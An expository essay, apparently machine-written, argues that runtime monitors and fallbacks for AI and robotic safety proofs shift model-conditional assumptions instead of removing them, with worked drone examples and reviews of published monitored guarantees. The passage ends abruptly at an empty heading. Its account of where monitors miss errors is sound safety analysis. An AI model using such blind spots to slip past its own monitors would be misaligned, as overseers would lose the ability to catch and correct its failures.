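# Whether statistical monitors of world models remove or only relocate the assumptions of safety proofs

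## Safety proofs, world models and monitors

In engineering and AI research, a safety proof is a mathematical argument that a controller or an AI system will not cause a specified harm, or will cause it only with a small, stated probability. Engineers have such proofs for parts of aircraft control and for collision avoidance in robots, and some researchers want them for far more capable AI systems. The proof is about a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, and the real surroundings may behave differently. One standard precaution is a monitor, which is software that compares observations with the model while the system runs and switches to a simpler controller when they disagree.

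### What a safety proof proves

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds safety guarantees from three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the environment responds to the AI system's actions. The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can audit.

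For example, if a delivery drone has to hover within two metres of a marked point, its world model would contain equations for how the drone responds to its rotors and how the wind pushes it. The specification would be the two-metre limit, and the verifier would be a program that searches for a proof that the drone stays within it.

The strongest certificates are proofs that a violation never happens, or firm upper bounds on its probability, though Dalrymple and colleagues also accept estimates that converge on a correct bound as computation grows. All of these certificates show that harm is impossible or improbable if the world follows the world model, so each is a *model-conditional proof*. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that, in control engineering, the guarantees engineers derive from a model are invalid when the real system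 deviates significantly from it.

Designers can make the "if" easier to satisfy by using a set of probability laws as the world model instead of a single law (a rule that gives a probability to every possible course of events). The verifier then has to prove safety for every law in the set. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human behaviour, where an accurate and readable model looks out of reach. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post that defends their approach, gives the example of a model in which a temperature stays below 50 but its exact value is left open, so the model can be correct without being precise. The drawback is that the verifier must also rule out harm in worlds that will never occur, so it may reject useful actions. The post acknowledges, for instance, that a cautious screen against DNA sequences that could help a virus enter human cells would also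 block some helpful gene therapies.

Another option is to estimate how often the model is wrong. In a deliberately simple example from Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a policy that is provably safe over n steps in the model should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over 1,000 steps, that is about 90% if ε is one in 10,000, but about 37% if ε is one in 1,000. The result therefore depends heavily on ε, which is itself a belief about the world that the proof cannot supply. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this, arguing that any strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the real world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

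### What a statistical test can promise

Suppose a drone's controller can handle any gust up to a certain strength, and an occasional stronger one. In the world model, each step has a 1% chance of a gust above that strength, independent of the other steps. Statisticians call observations independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when each is a separate draw from the same distribution. Suppose the safety proof also holds if strong gusts are rarer than this, so it requires only that the chance of one is at most 1% at each step, whatever happened before.

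The probability laws that meet this condition are the ones for which the safety proof holds. They form the *null class*, which the monitor tests. Any law outside the null class is an *alternative*, a particular way the world model can be wrong. For example, a world where strong gusts come on 5% of steps is one alternative, and a world where they come on 2% of steps is another.

The monitor counts strong gusts over 100 steps and raises an alarm if it finds four or more. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the probabilities of seeing none, one, two or three are about 0.366, 0.370, 0.185 and 0.061. These add up to 0.982, so the probability of an alarm is 0.018. It would be lower if gusts were rarer. The *false-alarm rate*, usually written α, is the largest probability of an alarm when the world follows a law in the null class, so here it is 1.8%. It can be calculated from the model and the alarm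 rule alone, without knowing anything about the actual weather.

What a safety engineer would more like to know is how often the monitor stays silent when the model is wrong. The *power* of a monitor is the probability that it raises an alarm, in time, under a given alternative, and the *miss rate* is one minus the power. For the same 100-step count, with strong gusts still independent but more frequent than the model allows, the figures are these:

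| True chance of a strong gust per step | Power | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 2% | 14% | 86% |
| 5% | 74% | 26% |
| 10% | 99% | 1% |

The monitor has one false-alarm rate but a different miss rate for each way the world model can be wrong. Each row of the table gives the miss rate for one of these ways, so using a miss rate requires choosing a row. The world model provides no basis for that choice, because every row describes a world in which the model is false.

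Longer observation makes any given excess in the gust rate easier to detect. Counting over 1,000 steps, with the alarm set at 18 strong gusts, keeps the false-alarm rate below 2% and raises the power against a true rate of 2% from 14% to about 70%. Against a true rate of 1.1%, the power is still only about 3%. During those 1,000 steps, the drone relies on a proof that may not apply to it.

Some alternatives do not fit in the table. Suppose five of every 100 steps are landing manoeuvres, and that strong gusts strike on 20% of those steps and never at other times. The average is still one strong gust per 100 steps. The model is badly wrong about landings, when a gust is most dangerous, yet the probability of counting four or more gusts is 0.7%, lower than the probability of an alarm when the model is exactly right. A monitor that counted gusts only during landings would do far better, but its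 designer would have to think of landings beforehand.

Published monitors have the same difficulty. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, treat the world model as the hypothesis under test and require the probability of any false alarm during a run, however long, to stay at or below α. If the drone's monitor kept restarting its 100-step count, the chance of at least one false alarm would pass one half after 38 rounds. Kurečka and colleagues avoid this with monitors that bet against the model at fair odds. They also warn that "validity alone says nothing about detection"; a monitor that never raises an alarm would meet the false-alarm requirement.

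Kurečka and colleagues use a running example of a small simulated world, a line of 13 cells on which an agent steps left or right. Under the model, the intended move succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85. In the true environment, a wind blows to the right, so moves to the right succeed with probability 0.95 and moves to the left with probability 0.55, both outside the model's range. They set α at 0.05 and had the agent choose left nine times in ten. A monitor that used the cells' coordinates raised the alarm after about 350 steps on average, while one that used only each outcome's probability under the model took about 1,200.

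When the agent was then allowed to choose left and right equally often, outcomes with a predicted probability of 25% happened 25% of the time overall, because the wind made them rarer in one direction and more common in the other. The monitor that used only predicted probabilities could no longer detect the error, and waiting longer would not have helped. Its false-alarm guarantee still held. Only the agent's behaviour had changed, not the wind, so the miss rate can depend on what the monitored system does as well as on the world and the monitor's design.

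*Alignment Monitoring* (2025) takes a related approach. It estimates how well a model's predictions score on average against the observed process, and gives error bounds that, with a chosen probability, hold at every moment of the run. An error that leaves the average unchanged will not show up in the estimate.

### From alarm to fallback

An alarm protects people only if something acts on it, so the design also includes a *fallback*, which is a simpler controller or a shutdown. At every step, the monitor reads the new observation and updates its test. The main controller keeps control until the evidence crosses the threshold, at which point the monitor raises the alarm and the fallback takes over.

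Control engineers have long used this arrangement, which they call run time assurance. Hobbs and colleagues begin their introduction to it with an incident from May 2016, when a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn and the F-16 fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic ground collision avoidance system detected the danger, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Simplex architecture, a widespread form of run time assurance, can switch control from an unverified advanced controller to a baseline controller. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can even replace advance verification of the baseline controller.

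The F-16's system monitors the aircraft's state to check whether it is about to hit the ground. The theory that Hobbs and colleagues set out for such systems derives its guarantees from a model of how the vehicle moves. A statistical monitor, such as the drone's gust counter, tests that model. A vehicle could carry both kinds of monitor, but a good record for state monitors is not evidence about statistical ones.

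Timing matters for either kind. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet crashed but can no longer brake in time. An alarm that comes after the last recoverable moment therefore counts as a miss, which is why the definition of power includes the words "in time". *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) similarly argues that runtime assurance needs a backup and a condition for switching to it, as well as an alarm. It recommends that evaluators report delay and recovery success alongside false alarms.

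The fallback also needs a safety argument. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so the system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. In their autonomous vehicle example, the backup has a more restricted specification and its own world model, which makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings. For the drone, the fallback might be a slow descent that is safe in much stronger wind. Its safety proof would also depend on a world model, but the model's assumptions would be easier to meet.

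### How advocates describe the monitor's role

Dalrymple and colleagues introduce runtime monitoring near the end of their paper, under the heading of "defence in depth", the engineering practice of stacking layers of protection. They write that it "might be desirable" to check, while the AI system runs, for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and to disable the system if any appear. They credit this arrangement with "additional safety", but the proof remains the main source of assurance.

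*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the monitor a larger role. It answers Andrew Dickson's objection that any guarantee will concern a simplified and uncertain representation of the world. The post accepts that the guarantees are about a model. It relies first on models broad enough to contain the true dynamics, and then on further layers of defence. One of these is a monitor that detects when data depart from the predictions. The system then falls back to a more conservative policy that restores safety. One example is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned to play entirely in simulation. The contact between the soft rubber and the ball was the hardest part to model, but an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. Nobody has certified how large the error can be, but the post suggests that a monitor could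 detect when real data deviate from the approximation and switch to a backup controller.

*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 thesis for the programme of that name at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), likewise lists run-time monitoring as "defense-in-depth". It also envisages systems in which one certificate covers the joint behaviour of a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller.

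None of these texts claims that a monitor makes a safety guarantee unconditional. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) recommends that designers monitor whether critical assumptions still hold at runtime, and maintains that safety conclusions should stay conditional on assumptions about dynamics, uncertainty bounds and operating conditions. Still, the advocates' description can suggest a stronger guarantee, because it follows the case in which the monitor notices the deviation. In the drone example, the proof covers a flight on which the gusts match the model, and the fallback covers a flight on which the alarm comes in time. Neither covers a flight on which the model is wrong and the count never reaches four. Does the combination of proof, monitor and fallback still rest on an assumption about the world, and if so, which one?

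## The argument that a monitor moves the assumption

The combination does still rest on an assumption about the world, though not the one it started with. According to the *relocation argument*, a monitor replaces the assumption "the model is right" with an assumption about how it can be wrong. The argument has four premises:

1. The safety proof bounds the probability of harm only in worlds that belong to the null class.
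2. In any other world, the monitor can prevent harm only if it raises the alarm in time.
3. Even after a timely alarm, people stay safe only if the fallback is safe in that world.
4. A designer can bound the monitor's miss rate for some ways of being wrong, but not for all of them at once.

On this argument, any bound on real-world harm requires assuming both that errors for which the monitor's miss rate has no bound are absent or rare, and that the fallback is safe in worlds where the model has failed.

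Errors with such a bound are called *listed errors* here, and the rest are *unlisted*. A list can be defined by a condition instead of written out item by item. The drone's 100-step gust count misses about 1% of the time when strong gusts come independently on 10% of steps, and less often when they are more frequent. "Independent strong gusts on at least 10% of steps" is therefore a list with a miss rate of at most about 1%. Extending the list down to 5% of steps raises the maximum miss rate to 26%. The gusts that strike only during landings are on neither list.

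The first three premises more or less follow from the definitions of a proof, a monitor and a fallback. The argument depends mainly on the fourth, which holds because there can always be a world that behaves as the model predicts until it is too late to act. The argument also concerns only what designers can prove. A drone may well fly safely where strong gusts come on 1.1% of steps, which is outside the null class, but nobody has proved that it will.

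Nobody appears to have published the argument in exactly this form. The closest is Al-Eryani (2026), *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, which observes that run time assurance guarantees assume the monitor's error is zero, or random with a known rate. The argument is against a plan that is at least ten years old. In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) pointed out that engineers cannot settle assumptions about a program's environment until they know what it will be. They proposed verifying the program under those assumptions and then monitoring the environment for violations. They also added a second verification step to ensure that every alarm corresponds to a real violation. That step protects against false alarms, but the relocation argument is about missed violations.

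### The bound in one line

With a number for each part, the conclusion becomes a bound:

Probability of harm ≤ proof's bound + (chance of a listed error × its miss rate) + chance of an unlisted error

We can derive it by sorting the possible worlds into three groups and assuming, for now, that the fallback never fails. If the model is right, the probability of harm is at most the proof's bound. If the model has a listed error, harm occurs only if the monitor misses the error, so the probability of harm is at most the miss rate. If the model has an unlisted error, nothing limits the probability of harm, so the bound has to count harm as certain. Multiplying each group's limit by the group's probability, adding the results, and rounding the probability that the model is right up to one gives the line above.

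Suppose the proof's bound is 0.0001, listed errors have a 5% chance of occurring, the monitor misses 1% of them, and unlisted errors have a 0.1% chance of occurring. The total is 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.0016. Unlisted errors account for 0.001 of this, more than the other two terms combined, even though they are fifty times less likely than listed errors.

| Design | Model right | Listed errors | Unlisted errors | Total |
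|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.0511 |
| Monitor with a 1% miss rate | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.0016 |
| Monitor that never misses a listed error | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.0011 |

On these figures the monitor is well worth having, since it cuts the bound by a factor of about 32. Even a perfect monitor for the same list would only reduce the bound to 0.0011. Lowering it further would require moving errors from the unlisted group to the listed one, which better tuning does not do. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* makes the same point about predictions: calibrating a model's probabilities will not add a hazard that lies outside the hypotheses the model represents.

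The monitor's value also depends on which group the errors fall into. If the two chances are swapped, to 0.1% for listed errors and 5% for unlisted ones, the same monitor lowers the bound only from 0.0511 to 0.0501.

A model can have a probability of being wrong even though its equations either contain an error or don't. Rushby makes a similar point about software in *Reliability of Monitored Systems*. A bug causes a failure every time the same circumstances recur, but the circumstances vary randomly, so the failures have a rate. In the same way, if a wind model is always wrong about landings in a narrow valley, the probability that it is wrong on a given flight is the probability that the flight lands in one.

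Engineers can estimate such a rate for listed errors by counting them, but for unlisted errors they can at best count past surprises. If unlisted errors affected one flight in 1,000, the probability of 3,000 independent flights without any would be about 5%, so a clean record of that length is fair evidence for a figure of 0.1%. This holds only if later flights resemble the earlier ones and somebody would have noticed a surprise, since an unlisted error that did no damage and set off no alarm leaves the same record as no error.

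An engineer can state the guarantee without assigning probabilities to worlds. The probability of harm is at most 0.0001 in every null-class world and at most 0.01 in every world with a listed error, and the guarantee gives no bound for other worlds. The assumption is then that the real world belongs to one of the first two groups.

### Three meanings of "relocate"

Saying that a monitor relocates the assumption could mean that the monitored design relies on the same assumption under another name, or that it relies on a weaker one. Enthusiasts for monitoring may instead conclude that the guarantee no longer depends on any assumption.

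The assumption behind a monitored design can be weaker than the proof's own, meaning that it is true in every world where the proof's assumption is true and in others besides. The claim that nothing has changed except the name is therefore too strong. The proof alone covers the null class. The monitored design adds a monitor and a fallback that is assumed to be safe whenever it takes over. In a null-class world, either the main controller stays in charge and the proof applies, or a false alarm hands control to the safe fallback. The monitored design therefore covers every world that the proof covered, as well as the worlds outside the null class in which the alarm comes in time. For the drone, these include worlds with strong gusts on 10% of steps, subject to the 1% miss rate.

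This comparison holds only if the fallback is also safe after false alarms. Suppose the drone's emergency descent injures someone once in every 100 uses, even in ordinary weather. With a false-alarm rate of 1.8%, false alarms contribute up to 0.00018 to the probability of harm, more than the 0.0001 the proof allows for the whole flight. In calm weather, the monitored drone would have a worse guarantee than an unmonitored one.

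A monitor that left no assumption would need a list of every possible error. Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world modelling from 0 to 5, according to how much safety each would provide if it worked. Level 4 uses models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law. Level 5 uses no world model and instead requires the safety specification to hold in all possible worlds. If monitors removed the assumption, adding one to a rough simulator (level 1) would give a guarantee as broad as level 5.

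That leaves the weaker assumption, and moving the burden in this way is often the whole purpose of the design. Hobbs and colleagues describe a school of thought that puts a heavy verification burden on the fallback controller, the monitor and the switching logic so that engineers can certify advanced controllers they cannot verify to current standards. A critic of a monitor therefore has to argue that it moves the assumption somewhere worse, not merely that it moves it.

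### The fallback's own assumption

Premise 3 adds a condition that the one-line bound left out. Gopinath (2026) states this condition in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, a paper on verifying systems with many interacting components. When a monitor triggers a switch to another controller, the new controller's guarantee "cannot rely without qualification on the same premise whose failure triggered the switch".

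Suppose ice forms on the drone's rotors. The main controller's model assumes full thrust, but the drone responds too slowly, and a monitor that compares commanded with actual movement promptly raises the alarm. The fallback is the slow descent, whose safety proof allows for much stronger wind. But a slow descent also needs thrust, so the drone may still fall even though the monitor worked correctly. The fallback's world model makes weaker assumptions about wind, which was what its designers had in mind, but it assumes just as much about the rotors as the main controller's model does.

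If the fallback fails 10% of the times it takes over after a listed error, that adds 0.05 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.005, to the earlier total of 0.0016. The bound is then about four times as high. Fallback failures contribute five times as much to it as unlisted errors do, so an engineer who knew this would work on improving the descent instead of the monitor.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) provides evidence that this gap occurs in practice. It describes a Simplex design that stayed safe in simulation. When the researchers moved it to physical hardware, they found dynamics that the model had left out and had to adjust how far ahead the system predicted to restore a safety margin. They suggest that future work include effects such as wheel slip and actuator delay in the verification itself, so that certified bounds could replace this sort of tuning.

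Two ways around the problem have limits. A designer can also monitor the fallback's model and add a still simpler fallback behind it, but the last controller will have nothing to take over from it. Alternatively, Mehmood and colleagues showed that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback. As *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes this design, the system switches to the fallback if it predicts that a couple more steps under the main controller would make recovery impossible, but that prediction also comes from a model.

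Some applications need a much stronger fallback assumption than others. A program that screens DNA orders can stop approving them, which will be safe in nearly any world, whatever else was wrong with its model. A car at speed has no comparably safe fallback. Gopinath warns against assuming that stopping, or asking a human for approval, is always safe, and asks for an argument that covers the particular condition that has failed.

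Gopinath also argues that a monitor sampling the world at intervals can establish that an assumption held at each sample, but not that it held throughout the next action. Periodic monitoring cannot protect an assumption that can fail arbitrarily fast before an irreversible step. The designer therefore needs a bound on how quickly things can change between samples, which is another claim about the world.

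### Whether the new assumption is easier to check

A weaker assumption is not always easier to check. Engineers can use flight data to test the assumption that the wind follows a particular model. It is weaker to assume that the wind either follows the model or departs from it in one of several listed ways, but this is hard to check because it rules out all other departures, including those nobody has thought of.

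A year without an alarm does not by itself show that the model is right. Gopinath argues that the absence of detected violations proves nothing about a premise unless somebody has established that the monitor is complete, meaning that it would have detected a violation. Gopinath recommends that monitors distinguish three conditions, "established", "violated" and "unknown", and count missing, stale or ambiguous evidence as "unknown". A count of three strong gusts in 100 steps is only weak evidence against a true rate of 1%, but it does not establish that rate.

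Researchers who study monitoring as a branch of logic have long worked with the same limitation. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, explains that a monitor usually observes only some of a system's actions, and only a finite part of a run that could go on forever, so its verdict may be inconclusive. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) gives an example in which a system violates its specification if a certain event happens within the first 20 time units, but the monitor cannot detect whether the event has happened. Without further information, the monitor can never reach a verdict, but given an assumption about which sequences of events the system can produce, it can declare the specification satisfied at time 16. That verdict depends entirely on the assumption. The method includes a separate verdict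 for observations that contradict the assumption, but it would not detect a false assumption that fits the observations.

Monitors also depend on the accuracy of their inputs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a monitor is valid only if physical and neural states are correctly translated into the symbolic events it reads. For example, a gust counter with a badly placed wind sensor does not correctly count the gusts that move the drone.

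However, some parts of the new assumption are easier to check than the old one. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) splits the assumptions of a safety proof into smaller ones, because one monitor can hardly check them all. For instance, one smaller assumption is that the system started in a safe region, and another is that its recent movements fit the equations. Each has its own monitor, which estimates the probability that the assumption holds. The researchers then calibrate the monitors on examples where they know whether the assumption held.

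In a test with a small car that has to climb a hill, one monitor's reported probability differed from the actual frequency by about 0.02 on average, and the other's by about 0.16. This kind of calibration is informative only about conditions like those in the examples, so it helps with the listed errors but not the unlisted ones.

Cheng (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, is more sceptical of such measures. The paper concerns detectors that warn when a neural network receives an input unlike its training data. Cheng argues that good scores on measures such as average calibration error are not enough to support a safety claim. He also argues that these detectors need even more rigour than usual because engineers use them to check another component. That seems right for detectors that are themselves neural networks. It is less of a worry for the drone's gust counter, because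 a short calculation gives its miss rate for any given gust rate. In both cases, the chance of an unlisted error remains hard to check.

### Whether anyone states it

Critics of safety proofs have made claims that resemble the relocation argument but are broader. Andrew Dickson, for example, objects that proofs are only about models. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Dickson's example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software was free of internal design errors, but no guarantee that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. This objection is in effect premise 1, and it applies to any proof about a physical system, with or without a monitor.

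Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, comes nearer to premise 4. In a comment quoted in the same post, Dietterich wrote that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because a proof would need a perfect measure of the system's own ignorance, which is impossible. A monitor with a bounded miss rate for every error would come close to being such a measure. But the remark is about proof in general, and Dietterich does not conclude that monitoring is futile. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) treats safety in open worlds as a control problem, in which engineers detect anomalies, near misses and departures from the intended operating conditions, and never regard the design as finished. On that view, engineers would look for unlisted errors and add them to the list.

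In a comment under the post, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, used the advocates' support for monitoring against them, calling runtime monitoring an excellent idea but one that would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This objection works against an unconditional guarantee, but a conditional one still needs a monitor to keep checking whether its condition holds.

Advocates reply that every approach rests on assumptions and that they write theirs down. Dalrymple and colleagues add that if nobody can build a world model accurate enough to show that a system meets its specification, then presumably nobody can ensure that it does by any other method. They also see a practical benefit in making developers specify their premises, because regulators and the public then have something definite to dispute. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* makes the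 more modest claim that this approach does not obviously need more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than its rivals.

This is a good answer to Dickson. Dependence on a model is not a serious objection to a method whose first step is to publish that model. It is less clear whether the reply extends to the monitor. Dalrymple and colleagues write that disabling the AI system once signs of an inaccurate model appear would ensure "no unaccounted for risk of unsafe behaviour". That applies only after the monitor detects something. If the model is wrong and the monitor detects nothing, the risk is unaccounted for, and the published world model does not include it.

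Engineering guidance partly fills the gap. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers specify five things for each condition they monitor: the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the alarm. The recommendation would be stronger with a sixth item, the violations the signal would not reveal, especially since the paper warns that monitors can fail through incomplete coverage. Gopinath asks for more, including the relation between observations and the formal state, the delay before detection, and the correctness of the fallback's response.

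Designers could also apply the advocates' own method to the monitor. They would add the listed errors to the world model and prove that the main controller, monitor and fallback are safe together in every world the larger model allows. The result would be another model-conditional proof, with a larger null class and an explicitly stated assumption. For the drone, the assumption would be roughly that strong gusts come independently, on at most 1% of steps or on at least 10%; that the rotors deliver enough thrust for a slow descent; and that anything else happens on fewer than one flight in 1,000. Anyone who read that would immediately ask about wind with strong gusts on 3% of steps, but being told only that the drone has a monitor would not prompt the question.

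## What published monitored guarantees assume

Some control engineers include the monitor in the theorem. Their guarantees cover the main controller, the alarm and the fallback together, so the assumption about missed errors must appear either as a term in the bound or as a condition on when the bound applies.

### A fallback the robot can always reach

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) gives the clearest example. Its robot finds its position with a camera and a neural network. The network is accurate in conditions like those it trained on, but rain or darkness can make its estimates arbitrarily bad. The safety proof holds only for estimates within a fixed distance of the truth. A larger error is a *perception fault*, and the monitor has to raise the alarm no later than the first one.

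After an alarm, the robot has to do without its camera. The theorem assumes that its few other measurements, such as its speed, stay accurate. The fallback takes the robot to a *recovery set*, a group of states in which it can stay safe using those measurements alone. For a drone, this could mean having landed away from traffic.

Reaching the recovery set is the difficult part, since a drone above a busy road cannot simply land. Sinha and colleagues use model predictive control (MPC), a method that plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Their version makes two plans each time, one for the task and one that leads to the recovery set without using the camera, in any wind within known limits. Both plans must begin with the same command, so after carrying it out the robot can still follow the rest of its escape route if the alarm sounds. In a simulated road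 crossing, the drone slowed down until it had found an escape route to the far side. A comparison drone that planned its escape only after the camera failed came down on the road.

If the robot starts with such a pair of plans and the alarm comes no later than the first perception fault, the robot never leaves its safe states, however large the fault is. This handles the fallback much better than assuming that stopping is always safe. The proof still assumes that the equations of motion, the wind limits and the remaining measurements are correct, so it would not hold if ice formed on the rotors.

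### An alarm calibrated on recorded faults

Sinha and colleagues use conformal prediction to make the alarm come in time. This family of statistical methods ranks a new case among recorded ones. Engineers first run the robot with a supervisor that has access to its true position. At the first perception fault in each run, they record an *anomaly score*, a number that should be higher when the camera image looks unfamiliar. In deployment, the monitor compares each new score with the recorded ones and stays silent only if nearly all the recorded scores are higher.

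Suppose the engineers have recorded 99 faults and choose a miss rate of 5%. The monitor stays silent only if at least 95 of the 99 recorded scores are higher than the new score. If the next fault comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses the fault if its score is among the lowest five, which happens 5% of the time.

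The gust counter had a known false-alarm rate, and its miss rate depended on the weather. Here the engineers instead fix the miss rate for one class of faults, and the false-alarm rate depends on how good the anomaly score is. If the score were unrelated to the faults, the miss rate would still be at most 5%, but the alarm would sound almost constantly.

Together, the alarm and the fallback give a guarantee for a whole run:

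Probability of safety ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(|A| + 1) − TV

Here δ is the chosen miss rate and |A| is the number of recorded faults. The term 1/(|A| + 1) accounts for the finite number of recorded faults, and is 0.01 when there are 99. TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In this formula, the two distributions are those of the faults during calibration and during deployment.

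Suppose the engineers calibrated in rain and darkness, but one deployment fault in five happens in fog, an unlisted error that produces lower anomaly scores than any recorded fault. If the other faults match the recorded ones, the TV term, which accounts for the fog, is 0.2, and the guaranteed probability of safety drops from 0.94 to 0.74. This drop is justified because the monitor misses 5% of the familiar faults and all of the foggy ones, which is 24% of all faults.

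Sinha and colleagues write that it is "not possible to tightly bound" TV without further assumptions. Their corollary assumes that each run's conditions, such as the weather, come from the same distribution in calibration and in deployment, and that the engineers calibrate with the same controller they deploy. The corollary then sets TV to zero, which leaves 1 − δ − 1/(|A| + 1). An assumption about the world has replaced the TV term. That assumption fails if a new kind of weather appears or if the frequency of the old kinds changes.

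The corollary's reasoning seems to need a small repair, though its conclusion still holds. TV compares the recorded faults only with deployment faults that no earlier alarm prevented. Those deployment faults will tend to have lower scores, so the two distributions can differ even when the weather is the same. But up to its first alarm or fault, a deployment run follows the same distribution as a calibration run, so the ranking argument directly limits the chance of a missed first fault.

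### What the alarm costs in data

Even with the weather fixed, low risks need a lot of data. If a monitor has n recorded faults and sounds the alarm at or above the lowest of their scores, it will miss the next fault with probability 1/(n + 1). To keep the total risk to δ without sounding the alarm at every step, the engineers need more than 1/δ − 1 recorded faults. They need more than 19 for a risk of 5%, and more than 9,999 for a risk of 0.0001, which the drone's proof allowed for a whole flight.

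This calculation assumes that every run contains a fault. If only one run in 100 does, a miss rate of 1% is enough for a total risk of 0.0001, and engineers need only about 100 recorded faults. But collecting 100 faults at that rate takes about 10,000 runs. When faults are rarer, engineers need fewer of them but wait longer for each, so the number of runs stays at about one divided by the target risk. They could collect faults faster by provoking them, for example by spraying water on the camera, but staged faults may not resemble natural ones, and then TV is no longer zero.

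Sinha and colleagues tested the method in X-Plane 11, a photorealistic flight simulator. An aircraft had to taxi down a runway while staying within six metres of the centre line. Its neural network was trained on 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings, and the proof tolerated errors of up to 1.3 metres in position and seven degrees in heading. In a third of the runs, one of seven disturbances, such as rain, snow, darkness or motion blur, began after 13 to 19 seconds and worsened over the next five seconds. The fallback was to brake to a stop.

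The researchers calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more. The miss rate stayed below the theoretical limit at every setting they tried, and false alarms were close to zero for risk levels down to 5%. With the risk level set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs in which the alarm stopped the aircraft would otherwise have failed.

These are good results from only 100 calibration runs. The weather in the test runs came from the same distribution as in the calibration runs, as the corollary requires, so the experiment supports the ranking argument but could not test the assumption about the weather. The number of runs also limits how strong the guarantee can be. If only the disturbed runs produced faults, 100 runs would yield about 33 faults, too few for a guarantee much below 3%.

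### Confidence in the proof's assumptions

A monitor can also report a probability instead of sounding an alarm. Ruchkin and colleagues use a formula to combine the estimates from separate assumption monitors into one confidence that the system is safe. That number is accurate only if the system is safe when the assumptions hold and usually unsafe when they fail. If the system often stays safe when they fail, the monitor will report low confidence in many safe situations.

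Ruchkin and colleagues express this second requirement with two numbers, e1 and e2. The number e1 is an upper limit on the share of safe runs among any real runs that the model cannot produce, and e2 is the same limit for runs that the model can produce but that violate the proof's assumptions. They prove that when the assumptions fail, the chance of safety is at most e1 + e2. If e1 is 0.05 and e2 is 0.10, at most 15% of such runs are safe.

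An upper limit on the chance of safety makes low confidence informative. The main theorem also uses this limit. If the combined confidence differs on average by at most e3 from the true chance that the assumptions hold, it differs on average by at most e1 + e2 + e3 from the true chance of safety.

An engineer who worries about missed failures will care more about a one-sided version. If the monitor overstates the chance that the assumptions hold by at most some amount, it overstates the chance of safety by at most the same amount. This version does not need e1 or e2, because the proof already covers the runs where the assumptions hold.

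These theorems have no TV term, but they rely on a similar assumption. All their probabilities are defined over an unknown distribution from which each run's starting state, dynamics and sensor behaviour are drawn. Engineers calibrate the monitors on runs from this distribution and assume that later runs will come from it too. If an underwater vehicle moves to colder water where its fins jam more often, its calibration may be badly wrong. The theorem would still be true, but its guarantee would cover only runs under the warmer-water conditions.

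The researchers tested the method on 2,002 simulated runs of their hill-climbing car and 194 runs of an underwater vehicle that had to keep a set distance from a pipeline. The car's hill was sometimes steeper than the proof assumed, and the vehicle had a one-in-three chance of a stuck fin. When the assumptions failed, the car was still safe 18% of the time and the vehicle 6% of the time, so a failed assumption was a good predictor of danger.

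One of the formulas multiplies the two monitors' estimates. When one safe and one unsafe case were picked at random, this product was higher for the safe case about 78% of the time for the car and 82% for the vehicle. Each monitor alone did worse in both studies. But at the confidence level where it was least accurate, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in both studies. Stricter calibration corrected this for the vehicle but not for the car.

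Those errors occurred even though the distribution had not changed, since the researchers calibrated on a random half of the runs and tested on the other half. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors as an early warning instead of a "final arbiter of safety". That seems right, since an error of 18 percentage points would be too large for the kind of guarantee the drone needs.

### Checking every step against the model

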